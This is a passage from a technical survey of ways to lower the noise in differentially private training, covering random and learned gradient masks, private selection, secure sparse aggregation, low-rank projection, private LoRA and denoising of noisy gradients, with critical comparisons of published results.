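A random mask does not depend on the data, so the server can publish it. Zhu and Blaschko draw a new mask only once per pass through the data, because changing it more often hurt training in their experiments.

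Their algorithm starts with no masking and raises the masked share steadily until the last pass. Masking a high share from the beginning slowed training, probably because early gradients are strong and lose more from masking than they gain from the lower noise.

Zhu and Blaschko tested two kinds of small network, one trained on pixels with about 550,000 parameters and one trained on ScatterNet features with about 187,000. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. Each figure is an average over five runs.

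| Dataset and network | ε = 1, full | ε = 1, masked | ε = 3, full | ε = 3, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ScatterNet | 62.4% | 63.2% | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 52.5% | 55.1% | 62.8% | 64.3% |
| SVHN, ScatterNet | 80.7% | 82.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| SVHN, pixels | 76.0% | 79.1% | 83.4% | 84.5% |

Masking helped in every comparison, by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points. Smaller versions of the networks gained 0.3 to 1.3 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The gains were larger at the smaller ε, which adds more noise, and usually for the networks with more parameters. But the masked networks had one more setting to tune, the final masked share, which gave them a slightly better chance of a good result.

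Random masks also save bandwidth. Zhu and Blaschko added masking to existing training recipes without retuning them, and could raise the share of masked coordinates to 70% or 90% by the end of training with no loss of accuracy. Because the share rises steadily from zero, clients would send 35% to 45% fewer numbers over the whole run.

### Masks from public data

If public data resembles the private data, the server can compute gradients on the public data and update only the coordinates where those gradients are largest. It can also start from a publicly pretrained model and choose which coordinates to update by the size of their weights, as in pruning. Either choice reveals nothing about the private data if the server makes it without using that data.

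Public data may match the private task poorly. Zhang and Xie argue that suitable public data is often missing where privacy matters most, as with clinical records, financial risk and rare diseases. A mask chosen using unrelated public data would retain about as much energy as a random one, so choosing it would mostly waste effort.

### TP-TopK: learning the mask from noisy gradients

Zhang and Xie published a method in June 2026 that needs no public data. TP-TopK, short for two-phase top-k, works as follows.

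1. Warm up. Run ordinary DP-SGD on all d coordinates for T₁ steps and keep the noisy gradients.
2. Score. For each coordinate, average the squares of its noisy gradient entries over the T₁ steps, then subtract v², the variance of the noise.
3. Select. Keep the k coordinates with the highest scores.
4. Continue. Starting from the warmed-up model, run DP-SGD on the selected coordinates only, masking each person's gradient before clipping it.

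The accountant adds up the privacy losses of the two training phases. Scoring and selecting coordinates use only noisy gradients that training has already released, so these steps are post-processing and add no privacy loss.

Subtracting v² makes the score an unbiased estimate of G², the square of the coordinate's true gradient. The same correction gave an estimate of S for the whole update. Because v² is the same for every coordinate, subtracting it does not change the ranking or the support that step 3 selects.

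#### How often the ranking is wrong

Let p be a coordinate with a larger true gradient than coordinate q. Zhang and Xie bound the probability that q nevertheless gets the higher score by

(4v⁴ + 4v²(G_p² + G_q²)) / (T₁(G_p² − G_q²)²).

The difference between the two scores has mean G_p² − G_q², and its variance is the numerator of the bound divided by T₁. The ranking can be wrong only if the difference differs from its mean by at least G_p² − G_q². Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that a random quantity is far from its mean, then gives the bound.

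In the running example, v is 0.001. Suppose the true update has length 0.3, and 1% of the coordinates hold half of its energy, spread evenly among them. The chance of ranking a coordinate outside this group above one inside it is then at most about 1.1/T₁, so 100 warm-up steps keep it to about 1% or less. If the update has length 0.1, the bound is about 25/T₁, and the same reliability takes about 2,200 steps. Chebyshev's inequality is loose, and Zhang and Xie note that the true error rate falls exponentially with T₁, so fewer steps may be enough.

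Their model treats the gradient as constant during the warm-up and leaves out the random choice of contributors. In a real network, many coordinates also lie close to the cut-off and are hard to rank, but misranking them does little harm because they have about the same energy.

Zhu and Blaschko had earlier ranked coordinates by the average of the noisy gradients from the previous pass through the data, and found that noise made the ranking effectively random. Zhang and Xie report that the supports chosen by their scores had much more energy than random ones even at ε = 1. The difference may come from the squaring, because a gradient that often changes sign averages close to zero but its square does not. But when the sign stays the same, the plain average is more sensitive to weak gradients.

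#### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and Xie compared TP-TopK with ordinary DP-SGD and with a version that runs the same warm-up and then picks at random which coordinates to update. The figures are averages over three runs.

| ε | Full DP-SGD | Warm-up, then random mask | Warm-up, then learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.2% | 63.2% | 64.4% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 68.5% | 72.3% | 72.8% |

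The learned mask beat full DP-SGD by 4 to 10 points, but the random mask achieved almost 90% of that gain. The learned ranking added only 1.2, 1.4 and 0.5 points. Zhang and Xie expected its advantage to shrink under stricter privacy, since more noise makes the ranking less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the advantage was instead smallest at ε = 8, the loosest privacy setting. On two easier image datasets, of handwritten digits and clothing, the learned ranking added at most about 0.3 points.

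We doubt that the lower noise explains most of the gap to full DP-SGD. In a separate test at ε = 8, Zhang and Xie varied the share of coordinates kept. The random mask reached 71.9% accuracy when it kept a fifth of them and 72.4% when it kept four fifths. Keeping four fifths removes only 20% of the noise energy, yet accuracy was 4 points above that of full DP-SGD. Both masked versions also have a warm-up and a separate second phase, which full DP-SGD lacks. Zhang and Xie do not report a two-phase run that kept every coordinate, which would show how much the schedule contributes. On CIFAR-10, the random masks of Zhu and Blaschko gained only 0.3 to 2.6 points over baselines with a tuned clipping norm and training length.

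Zhang and Xie's baseline is also weak for its privacy budget. At ε = 8, De and colleagues reached 81.4% with full DP-SGD, 13 points above that baseline and almost 9 above the learned mask. At ε = 1, De and colleagues reached 56.8%, close to Zhang and Xie's baseline, and the learned mask was 7.6 points better. Sparsification may help when noise is strong, but the ScatterNet network in Zhu and Blaschko's experiments had already reached 62.4% at ε = 1 without a mask. Zhang and Xie do not name their network or give its number of parameters, so we can't separate the effect of the mask from that of the architecture.

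Zhang and Xie's comparison with earlier methods doesn't settle this either. It lists identical figures for their own random mask and for Zhu and Blaschko's method on all three datasets. Zhu and Blaschko reported different numbers, such as 87.0% instead of 85.0% for clothing pictures at ε = 1.

#### Dividing the budget between the phases

A longer or less noisy warm-up improves the ranking but leaves less of the privacy budget for the second phase. Zhang and Xie tried nine splits on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, giving the warm-up 20%, 30% or 40% of the training time and 20%, 30% or 40% of the privacy budget.

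| Warm-up's share of training time | 20% of budget | 30% of budget | 40% of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69.1% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 70.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| 40% | 70.4% | 70.6% | 69.9% |

The best split gives the warm-up 30% of each, and the main comparison uses the accuracy from that split. Two of the other splits did worse than the random mask's 69.7%, so the learned mask's advantage depends on getting the split roughly right. Zhang and Xie report no search over splits for the random mask, which does not need an accurate ranking and might do better with a shorter warm-up.

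#### Detecting eye disease

Zhang and Xie also trained a model from scratch at ε = 8 on EyePACS, a set of retina photographs, to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. In the table, sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that the model flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it classified as healthy. AUC is the probability, as a percentage, that the model scores a random diseased eye higher than a random healthy one, so random guessing gives 50.

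| Training | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 71.3 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Full DP-SGD | 61.4 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Random mask | 66.8 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Learned mask | 68.2 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Full DP-SGD classified nearly every eye as healthy, including almost all the diseased ones, which would make it useless for screening. The model trained without privacy also missed 39% of the diseased eyes. Part of DP-SGD's failure comes from the fixed cut-off score for reporting disease, and a lower cut-off would have caught more cases. AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so it is the fairer comparison. The random mask recovered about half of the AUC lost to privacy, and the learned mask about two thirds.

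### Private selection

An algorithm can also use the raw data to choose coordinates privately. The sparse vector technique does this with a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a sum over all contributors exceeds a threshold. Each person may add between 0 and 1 to each sum.

1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold and keep the result secret.
2. For each question, add fresh Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to the sum. Answer yes if the result exceeds the noisy threshold, and no otherwise.
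3. Stop at the first yes.

The whole series of answers is ε-differentially private, however many times the answer is no. One person can change each sum by at most 1, and shifting the secret threshold by 1 is enough to hide all those changes at once. For a million questions at ε = 1, there is a 99% probability that every answer is correct to within about 153 people. This margin grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, so a billion questions would raise it only to about 208.

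Zhu and Blaschko note that researchers have used private selection only where gradients are obviously sparse, partly because a good threshold is hard to choose.

#### Embedding tables

The clearest case is the embedding table of a language model, which has a row of parameters for each word. A person's gradient is nonzero only in the rows for words in their text, but ordinary DP-SGD still has to add noise to every row to hide which words those are.

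Suppose the million parameters of the running example form a table with 20 numbers for each of 50,000 words, and the algorithm counts at most 100 different words per person. It can first release noisy counts of how many people used each word, then update only the rows with high counts. One person changes the vector of counts by a length of at most √100 = 10, so with a noise multiplier of 3, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 30. If the algorithm keeps the rows whose noisy count exceeds 120, only about two unused words pass by chance on average.

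Two Gaussian releases with noise multipliers σ₁ and σ₂ have the same privacy loss as one release whose multiplier σ satisfies 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². To keep the total at σ = 1, the noise multiplier for the gradient has to rise from 1 to 1.06. If 500 words pass the threshold, the update has 10,000 coordinates, and the noise energy falls from 1 to about 0.011. The drawback is that a word used by fewer than about 120 of the 1,000 contributors will usually not be updated in that step. The threshold does not depend on the number of contributors, so with 100,000 contributors, only about 0.12% of them would need to use a word.

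#### Theory for truly sparse vectors

Asi, Feldman and colleagues (*Complexity of Differentially Private Selection via Federated APIs*, October 2026) study what an analyst can learn when data stays on people's devices and only a few approved operations can access it. The usual operation returns a noisy sum. They prove that with noisy sums alone, finding the best of d candidates requires data from about √d/ε people, even when the best candidate's average score is well ahead of the rest and the analyst can choose each request based on earlier answers.

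The proof treats the noise as the sum of equal shares added by each of the n people, as in distributed differential privacy. Any algorithm that uses noisy sums is therefore also a local protocol, but its privacy loss, measured by the squared size of a contribution relative to the noise variance, is n times larger. If the original algorithm's loss is ρ, known results for local protocols require n to be at least about d/(nρ), so n must be at least about √(d/ρ).

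Asi and colleagues therefore propose adding the sparse vector technique as a second approved operation. The analyst starts with a high threshold and lowers it until the operation answers yes for some candidate. That candidate's total score is within about log(d)/ε of the best, which is as close as a trusted server could get. The simple version needs up to about d·n questions, and a more elaborate one needs slightly more than d. Asi and colleagues suggest running the operation in sealed hardware or splitting it between two servers, since it is only a few lines of code that auditors would have to check once.

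They apply this to estimating the average of long vectors when at most k entries of the true average are non-zero. The method selects k coordinates one at a time, then measures only those. If the algorithm instead limits each coordinate separately and releases all of them, the privacy noise has a length proportional to d/(nε). With selection and a small δ, the error is proportional to k·log(d)/(nε), omitting factors common to both. For d = 1,000,000 and k = 100, k·log(d) is about 1,400, or roughly 1/700 of d. Sampling error, which comes from having only n people, also shrinks from about √(d/n) to √(k·log(d)/n).

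These results matter less for ordinary DP-SGD than they might seem to, because the √d lower bound assumes that one person can fully affect all d scores at once. A clipped gradient has length at most C, so a noisy sum already measures every coordinate with noise of only σC. Noisy sums work much worse for votes, where each person can name many coordinates at full strength. Most gradients, including those Zhang and Xie measured, are also only approximately sparse.

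### Clover: when clients choose different coordinates

In federated learning, a client can save bandwidth by sending only the k largest entries of its update. But different clients usually have different largest entries, and the random masks that hide each message in secure aggregation cancel only if every client sends a number for the same positions. Xu and colleagues describe workarounds by other researchers, in which the server picks one random set of positions for everybody, picks a set with public data, or collects the union of all the clients' sets. A random set loses much of the signal, suitable public data may not exist, and clients' sets overlap so little that sharing one set harms training.

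Xu and colleagues built Clover, a system that lets each client keep its own top-k set. It relies on three servers run by organisations that do not collude. A client splits each number into three random shares that add up to it and gives each server two of them, so no single server can work out the number. The positions are harder to hide. A client could split them into shares too, but the servers would then need a very resource-intensive protocol to add each value at a secret position.

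Clover hides the positions with shuffles. The client moves its k non-zero values to the front of the vector, so the shuffle that puts them back in place encodes their positions. The client breaks this shuffle into three, which the servers apply in turn to the shares, refreshing the shares with new randomness after each one. Two of the shuffles are random, so the client can send short seeds from which the servers generate them. The remaining shuffle corrects for the random ones, and the client sends only its first k entries because the rest would just move zeros around. Each server knows two of the three shuffles, which is not enough to find the original positions.

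A client with a support of k coordinates sends about 8k numbers, whatever the size of the model. In the running example with a 1% support, this is 80,000 numbers, compared with a million for the full update and 20,000 for an unprotected list of values and positions. Splitting the positions into shares would take 120,000. The servers do much more work, because they rebuild every client's vector at full length and, in the example, exchange about six million numbers per client during the three shuffles.

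This still takes far less communication and computation than the general protocol for writing at secret positions. For 100 vectors of 100,000 entries, 1% of them non-zero, Clover needed up to 1,602 times less communication between servers and up to 12,041 times less server computation. Protecting against one server that actively cheats multiplies the communication between servers by about 2.7 and the running time by up to 3.7.

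The servers also generate the privacy noise together. Each draws its own noise and splits it into shares, and a statistical test checks that the draws follow the right distribution. Xu and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of federated training with a trusted server and no sparsification. We would not expect it to be much better, because Clover saves bandwidth without reducing the noise. The total needs noise in all d coordinates because the clients' sets may together cover any of them, and which ones they cover is private.

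### Different random coordinates from each client

Clients can send much less if each one picks its own random coordinates and nobody who sees the result knows which client sent which coordinates. *Privacy Amplification via Compression* (Chen, Song et al., 2023) analyses a version in which each client sends each coordinate independently with probability γ. A trusted server sums the values it receives for each coordinate, divides by nγ and adds noise.

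Suppose γ is 1% in the running example. Each client sends about 10,000 numbers, and the server receives values from about 10 clients for each coordinate. The server has to multiply each value by 100 to make up for the missing ones. After this scaling, a client's message has about 10 times the Euclidean norm of its full update, so the noise would also have to be 10 times as large if the positions were public.

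Keeping the positions secret removes this penalty. An attacker who sees only the final average does not know whether a given client contributed to a given coordinate, and each client had only a 1% chance of doing so. When the noise is large compared with any single entry, sampling at rate γ cuts the privacy loss by a factor of about 1/γ², or 10,000 here. Weighting each entry 100 times as heavily raises the loss by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and the noise can stay roughly as it was.

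This works only if no client's update is concentrated in a few coordinates, where a single entry could stand out from the noise. Chen and colleagues therefore apply a transformation that spreads each update evenly, so that no entry is much larger than C/√d. They then round every entry at random to one of two values, so each takes one bit to send.

Sampling adds error because each coordinate's average now comes from only a few clients. In the example, it adds about 0.1 to the squared error, ignoring a constant from the spreading step, compared with 1 from the noise. Each client sends about 10,000 bits instead of the 32 million needed for a million 32-bit numbers. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, nε² bits per client are enough to match the accuracy of the uncompressed method for ε up to about 1, and that no unbiased method can match it with fewer. With 1,000 clients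 and ε = 1, that is about 1,000 bits, regardless of the number of parameters.

The experiments used artificial vectors, not a trained model. With 50 bits per client, the method matched the accuracy of the uncompressed one up to ε of about 0.5, for vectors of both 500 and 5,000 entries. This reduced communication tenfold for the shorter vectors and a hundredfold for the longer ones. At larger ε, sampling error dominated and the uncompressed method was more accurate.

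The scheme saves only bandwidth, since the noise still covers all d coordinates. It also needs a trusted server, because the server sees which client sent which coordinates. Secure aggregation cannot replace the trusted server here, since it requires all clients to send the same coordinates, and it needs about n times as many bits for the same accuracy. A shuffler, which mixes all the messages and removes the senders' names before the server sees them, can replace it. Clients then have to add noise to their own messages and send them over several rounds of shuffling, which takes about log d times as many bits as with a trusted server.

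## Projecting updates into fewer dimensions

Sparsification works when a gradient's energy lies in a few coordinates. Often the energy lies instead in a few directions that each combine many coordinates. Projection keeps only each gradient's components along k chosen directions, which reduces the noise as much as a support of k coordinates would. It is difficult to find directions that hold most of the energy without using up the privacy budget on the search.

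### Measuring low-rank structure

Zhou, Wu and Banerjee (2020), in *Bypassing the Ambient Dimension*, looked for structure in the gradients of many training examples, using a network with about 130,000 parameters trained on handwritten digits. For each pair of gradient entries, they averaged the product over the examples, which gives a d × d matrix. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the average squared size of the gradients along one of them. Throughout training, with or without privacy noise, a few eigenvalues were far larger than the rest.

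The other way is to look within a single layer. The gradient of an m × n weight matrix is also an m × n matrix, and singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of patterns. Each pattern combines one direction among the m rows with one among the n columns, and its strength is a singular value. The squared singular values add up to the gradient's energy. A matrix that needs only r patterns has rank r.

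Noisy gradients never have exactly low rank, so researchers use approximate measures of rank. Shanmugam and colleagues define the effective rank as the square of the sum of the singular values, divided by the sum of their squares. Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10. In one convolutional layer, adding privacy noise (ε = 4) raised the gradient's effective rank from 6 to 483, because the noise is equally strong in every direction.

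A matrix with a high effective rank can still be compressible. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 1 and a thousand of 0.01 has an effective rank of 110, yet its largest singular value accounts for 91% of its energy. The break-even test for compression therefore needs the energy share rather than the effective rank.

### From k noisy numbers to a full update

Let V be a d × k matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. One step then works as follows.

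1. Compute Vᵀg, the k components of each contributor's gradient g.
2. Clip this short vector to length C.
3. Sum over the contributors, add noise with standard deviation σC to each of the k numbers, and divide by n.
4. Multiply the result by V to get an update with d entries.

Multiplying by V does not change a vector's length, so the noise in the final update has length σC√k/n. With k = 1,000 in the running example, that is about 0.03 instead of 1. The noise still affects all million parameters, but its standard deviation on each is about 0.00003.

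V may depend on the private data only through results that are already differentially private. Storing V at 32 bits per number takes 4 gigabytes for a thousand directions with a million entries each, and would take 4 terabytes for a thousand directions in a model with a billion parameters.

### Directions from public data

Zhou and colleagues' method, projected DP-SGD, takes V from public examples. At every step, it computes the gradients of a small public dataset and uses the top k eigenvectors of their second-moment matrix as V. It then clips the private gradients and adds noise in all d dimensions, as DP-SGD does, and projects the noisy result onto V. The projection is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee for people in the private dataset, but the public examples get no protection.

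Zhou and colleagues prove an error bound with k in place of d in the noise term. A second term, for the error in the estimated directions, shrinks as the public dataset grows and, under their assumptions about the gradients, increases only logarithmically with d. They also consider estimating the directions privately from the private data, but the known methods have an error proportional to √d, which brings back the original problem.

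Zhou and colleagues tested projected DP-SGD on a network with about 25,000 parameters, using 10,000 private images and 100 public ones. It was more accurate than ordinary DP-SGD at ε of 0.42 or less on handwritten digits (with k = 50), and at ε of 0.72 or less on images of clothing (with k = 70). Ordinary DP-SGD was more accurate at larger ε, which they attribute to the projection discarding part of the gradient.

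That crossover comes earlier than the one-step progress test suggests. At ε = 1.09 the noise multiplier was 4 and the batch size 250, so the full noise vector had a length of about 2.5. With that much noise, projecting onto 50 directions that held 15% of the gradient's energy would make more progress per step than the full update. Either the public directions held less than that, or the losses from projection built up over the run. The second could happen because noise partly averages out over many steps, but the parts of the gradient that the public examples consistently miss are not recovered.

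#### Keeping the remainder

Gradient embedding perturbation, from *Do Not Let Privacy Overbill Utility*, avoids discarding anything. *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance* (2023) gives the steps:

1. Find k perpendicular directions from public examples.
2. Split each private gradient into its k components along them, called the embedding, and the remainder, called the residual, which still has d entries.
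3. Clip the two parts separately, with clipping norms S₁ and S₂, and add noise to each.

If the directions capture most of every gradient, the residual is short, so a small S₂ is enough and less noise is added to the d residual entries. Suppose every gradient in the example has length 1 and 1,000 public directions contain 90% of its energy. The residual then has length 0.32. Two releases share the privacy budget, so with an equal split both noise multipliers rise from 1 to 1.41. The noise has length 0.04 on the averaged embedding and 0.45 on the residual, so the total is less than half that of DP-SGD. If the directions contained 99% of the energy, the total would be about 0.15.

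Zhou and colleagues criticize gradient embedding because the noise on the residual still grows with √d. Gradient embedding reached 74.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 95.1% on house numbers at ε = 8. A year later, De and colleagues reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 at the same ε with full-dimensional noise and better training methods.

### Directions from the training history

Public data is unnecessary if earlier steps of private training already show where the gradient tends to point. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Private Learning via Low-rank Reparametrization*, use this idea one weight matrix at a time. They rewrite an m × n matrix W as

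W = LR + (W − LR),

where L is m × r, R is r × n, and r is usually below 10. The sum equals W, so the network's outputs do not change. Training treats the part in brackets as fixed and computes gradients only for L and R.

If the columns of L and the rows of R are perpendicular and have length 1, these small gradients are projections of the full gradient G. The gradient for L is GRᵀ and the gradient for R is LᵀG. The algorithm clips each contributor's pair, sums the pairs and adds noise. From the noisy versions A and B it builds the update

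AR + LB − LLᵀAR,

where the last term removes the overlap that the other two both contain. Without noise, this is exactly G projected onto the matrices whose columns or rows lie in the chosen directions.

Suppose the million parameters of the running example form one 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. With r = 8, L and R have 16,000 entries in total, so the noise energy falls from 1 to about 0.016. The computer also stores 16,000 numbers per contributor instead of a million, and L and R are far smaller than the 4-gigabyte V above.

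The algorithm computes L and R from the total change in the weights since the start of training. At every step, it approximates the strongest patterns in that change by repeated multiplication. During a short warm-up, it uses the weights themselves instead. The weights and their total change are both outputs of private training, so computing L and R from them doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Yu and colleagues prove that past changes give the best directions for linear regression, and rely on experiments for deep networks. When they fine-tuned BERT at ε = 8, it averaged 83.9% on four language tasks, within 5% of the non-private model.

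#### Adding sparsity to low rank

In *Scaling Private Deep Learning with Low-Rank and Sparse Gradients*, Ito, Liew and colleagues (2022) reduce the number of noisy numbers further with a method called LSG. LSG scores each row and column of W by the sum of its absolute weights, then freezes the rows of L and columns of R that correspond to the lowest scores. The scores use only weights that are already private, so computing them uses no extra privacy budget. Freezing half of L and R in the example leaves 8,000 noisy numbers.

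Ito and colleagues trained a 28-layer wide residual network from scratch on CIFAR-10.

| Method | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1.7 | ε = 3.3 | ε = 6.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 23.2% | 35.1% | 48.4% | 59.9% |
| Sparsity only | 23.4% | 35.2% | 48.4% | 60.2% |
| Low rank only | 41.5% | 50.4% | 57.2% | 61.9% |
| LSG | 42.2% | 50.9% | 58.1% | 62.5% |

The low-rank runs gained 18 points at the strictest setting and 2 at the loosest, as expected from a method that reduces noise. However, they used batches of 1,000 and 200 passes through the data, while DP-SGD used batches of 350 and 100 passes. DP-SGD could not use the larger batch because the individual gradients did not fit into 32 gigabytes of memory. Part of the gain therefore comes from the memory saving, which allowed a larger batch and so less noise per step. Full-dimensional DP-SGD with more computation does much better than any row of the table.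 De and colleagues reached 56.8% at ε = 1 and 71.9% at ε = 4 with a shallower network.

On CIFAR-10, adding sparsity to low rank raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. It helped more when Ito and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to classify film reviews at ε = 3.3. Freezing half of L and R raised accuracy from 88.3% to 90.4% with r = 8, and from 85.4% to 89.4% with r = 2. DP-SGD on all parameters reached 81.0%, but that is a weak baseline, since Mohammady and colleagues reached 87.2% with the same model on film reviews at a lower ε of 0.54, using ordinary Gaussian noise.

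Two of their variants failed. One froze randomly chosen entries. The other sparsified the finished update, which did not help because clipping and noise had already affected the numbers it was built from.

### Private LoRA

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a pretrained model by freezing each weight matrix W and training a small correction LR that the model adds to it. Private LoRA applies DP-SGD only to the entries of L and R. It needs no separate search for directions, since training adjusts L and R directly, and its privacy loss is that of DP-SGD. LoRA limits the total change over the run to rank r, whereas reparametrisation picks new directions at every step and changes W itself.

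If the parameter count were the main obstacle to private training, LoRA should beat full fine-tuning, because it adds noise to far fewer coordinates. Mulrooney, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection*, using RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, and 512 training examples per class. They compared private LoRA with DP-Adam, which trains all the parameters and feeds the noisy gradients of DP-SGD to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Over six classification tasks, private LoRA was on average 1.8 points less accurate than DP-Adam at ε = 2 and 1.4 points less accurate at ε = 6. Without privacy, the two methods differed by about 0.3 points.

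Shanmugam and colleagues also found that fine-tuning all parameters was more accurate than LoRA when they fine-tuned an image model on CIFAR-100 at ε = 4. DP-Adam on all parameters reached 89.7%, while LoRA with r = 8 reached 85.6% to 86.8%, depending on the optimiser. These results fit the earlier finding that fine-tuning gradients are concentrated in few directions. Noise in the other directions then does little harm, so removing it with LoRA helps little. LoRA is still a strong practical choice when memory is limited.

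### Random projection

A random subspace needs no public data or history, but it contains no information about the gradient. On average, k random perpendicular directions hold a share k/d of the signal's energy and the same share of the noise, as a random support does. Zhou and colleagues tested a random subspace with k = 800, and at most values of ε it did not improve on ordinary DP-SGD.

Rescaling does not avoid this. Suppose G is an m × n gradient and P is a random m × r matrix whose entries have mean zero and variance 1/r. The r × n matrix PᵀG has the same energy as G on average. The algorithm adds noise of standard deviation v to each entry of PᵀG, then multiplies by P to return to the original size. Each entry of the result contains a sum of r noise terms, each with variance v²/r, so every parameter has noise of variance v², as in DP-SGD. The signal is correct on average, but the projection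 adds an error with about m/r times the signal's energy.

To do better, the server has to decode the short vector instead of just multiplying it back to full length. Farokhi's method decodes it with compressed sensing, which works only if the true update is close to sparse, so the saving comes from the sparsity.

#### Saving memory

Random projection can still be worthwhile because it saves memory. DP-GRAPE, the method of Mulrooney and colleagues, projects each contributor's gradient layer by layer as training computes it, then clips the projected gradients and adds noise. The computer therefore never has to hold all the full-size gradients, and it can regenerate P from a random seed instead of storing it. As the noise calculation above would suggest, the method's error bound has the same √d factor as DP-SGD's, though the two bounds differ by a factor that depends on the number of layers.

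Fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large with a batch of 40 took 24.4 gigabytes of memory with DP-GRAPE and 78.1 with DP-Adam. DP-GRAPE also fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter language model on one 80-gigabyte processor, where DP-Adam ran out of memory even with one example at a time. The table gives the accuracies of RoBERTa-Large at ε = 2, averaged over three runs.

| Task | DP-Adam | Private LoRA | DP-GRAPE |
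|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 90.5% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 47.5% | 47.1% | 44.5% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 74.6% | 74.7% | 79.6% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 70.3% | 65.7% | 68.8% |
| Inference (RTE) | 72.8% | 69.2% | 72.8% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 85.0% | 83.2% | 88.1% |

Across these tasks and both values of ε, DP-GRAPE averaged about one point more than DP-Adam. When Mulrooney and colleagues trained an image model with 85 million parameters from scratch, DP-GRAPE scored 1.3 points higher than DP-Adam on handwritten digits, 2.5 lower on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 lower on CIFAR-100. The two methods are therefore about equally accurate, and DP-GRAPE's advantage is that it uses less memory.

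They also tried clipping the full gradients, adding noise in all dimensions, and then keeping only the part along the strongest directions of earlier noisy gradients. This did 12.1 points worse than DP-Adam on the digits, 7.8 worse on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 worse on CIFAR-100. These directions are unreliable because, in their measurements, clipping and noise had made the singular values so similar that no direction stood out.

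#### Projection combined with decaying noise

Jiang, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Utility and Privacy*, combine a random projection with noise that decreases during training. They scale each gradient to a length of about 1, average the gradients, project the average, add noise and map the result back to the original dimension. Their ablation on clothing images tests the projection and the decreasing noise separately.

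| ε | DP-SGD | Projection only | Decaying noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 60.4% | 65.5% | 71.3% |
| 2 | 52.9% | 67.4% | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 53.3% | 58.8% | 52.4% | 74.2% |
| 6 | 57.0% | 54.6% | 56.6% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 58.5% | 63.0% | 55.7% | 75.7% |

Projection alone helped at three values of ε and hurt at two. The combination gave the best results at every ε, but DP-SGD did better at ε = 1 than at ε = 8, which suggests poor tuning or very noisy experiments. All the figures are well below the 87.0% that Zhu and Blaschko reported at ε = 1 on the same kind of images.

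Jiang and colleagues' privacy proof also has a gap. They treat the projection as post-processing and take the sensitivity as 1, but their algorithm projects before it adds noise, so the sensitivity is the furthest one person can move the projected average. A random matrix preserves most lengths closely but can stretch some directions by a factor of about 1 + √(d/k). The algorithm draws a new matrix each time, so a large stretch is unlikely and the true ε is probably only slightly higher than the stated one. Clipping after the projection, as DP-GRAPE does, removes the problem.

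*LoRA and Privacy* (2026) studies a mechanism that replaces added noise with a random projection. It multiplies an average vector by a random matrix whose mean is a multiple of the identity, so the result points in roughly the same direction as the average while the randomness hides individual contributions. The mechanism suits uses that depend only on direction, such as ranking documents by similarity or taking a step along an average gradient. Its main application is private LoRA.

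### Cleaning the gradient after the noise

An algorithm can also add the full noise first and look for low-rank structure afterwards, as post-processing. Whether this works depends on how the noise spreads over the singular values.

In the 1,000 × 1,000 example, the noise on the averaged update has a total length of 1, but it is spread over 1,000 singular values, the largest of which is only v(√m + √n), or about 0.063. Suppose the true update has length 0.1 and consists of one pattern. Random matrix theory predicts that the top singular value of the noisy matrix is about 0.11, well above the largest from noise alone. The corresponding pattern has a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the true one (1 means the same direction), compared with only 0.1 for the whole noisy update.

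However, a pattern with a singular value below a sharp limit of v(mn)^(1/4), about 0.032 here, does not show up in the largest singular values, and the strongest noisy pattern is unrelated to it. The same update spread evenly over ten patterns would have singular values of 0.1/√10, or about 0.032, right at the limit.

#### Denoising matrices

Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025) apply this theory layer by layer in *Sample-Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning via Gradient Matrix Denoising*. If the top singular value of a layer's noisy gradient is above the noise limit by a preset margin, they drop every pattern below the limit and shrink the others by the amount the theory prescribes. They then rescale the layer's gradient to its original length, since shrinking one layer relative to the others can point the whole update in the wrong direction. If the top singular value doesn't clear the margin,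 they leave the gradient unchanged, because denoising would often make it worse.

Dadsetan and Rudzicz fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on four language tasks at ε = 6.7, with and without denoising. Denoising shortened the time to reach 90% or 95% of a reference accuracy in every case where both versions reached it. On one task the smaller model needed 200 steps instead of 400. After 400 steps, accuracy was higher with denoising in five of eight comparisons, by up to 4.6 points, and lower in three, by at most 0.7 points. They could not explain the drops in accuracy, since their measurements showed better-aligned gradients throughout. They recommend the method mainly for saving training time.

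#### Orthogonalisation

Shanmugam and colleagues go further. They average the noisy gradient with the gradients of recent steps, then set all singular values of the result to 1. The update keeps its patterns, but they all become equally strong. This is the main operation of Muon, an optimiser popular in non-private training. Equalising the strengths stops strong patterns from dominating the step, but it also makes patterns that are pure noise as strong as the rest.

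They derive a condition for when the strongest true pattern survives:

B > σC(√m + √n) / (s₁ − s₂).

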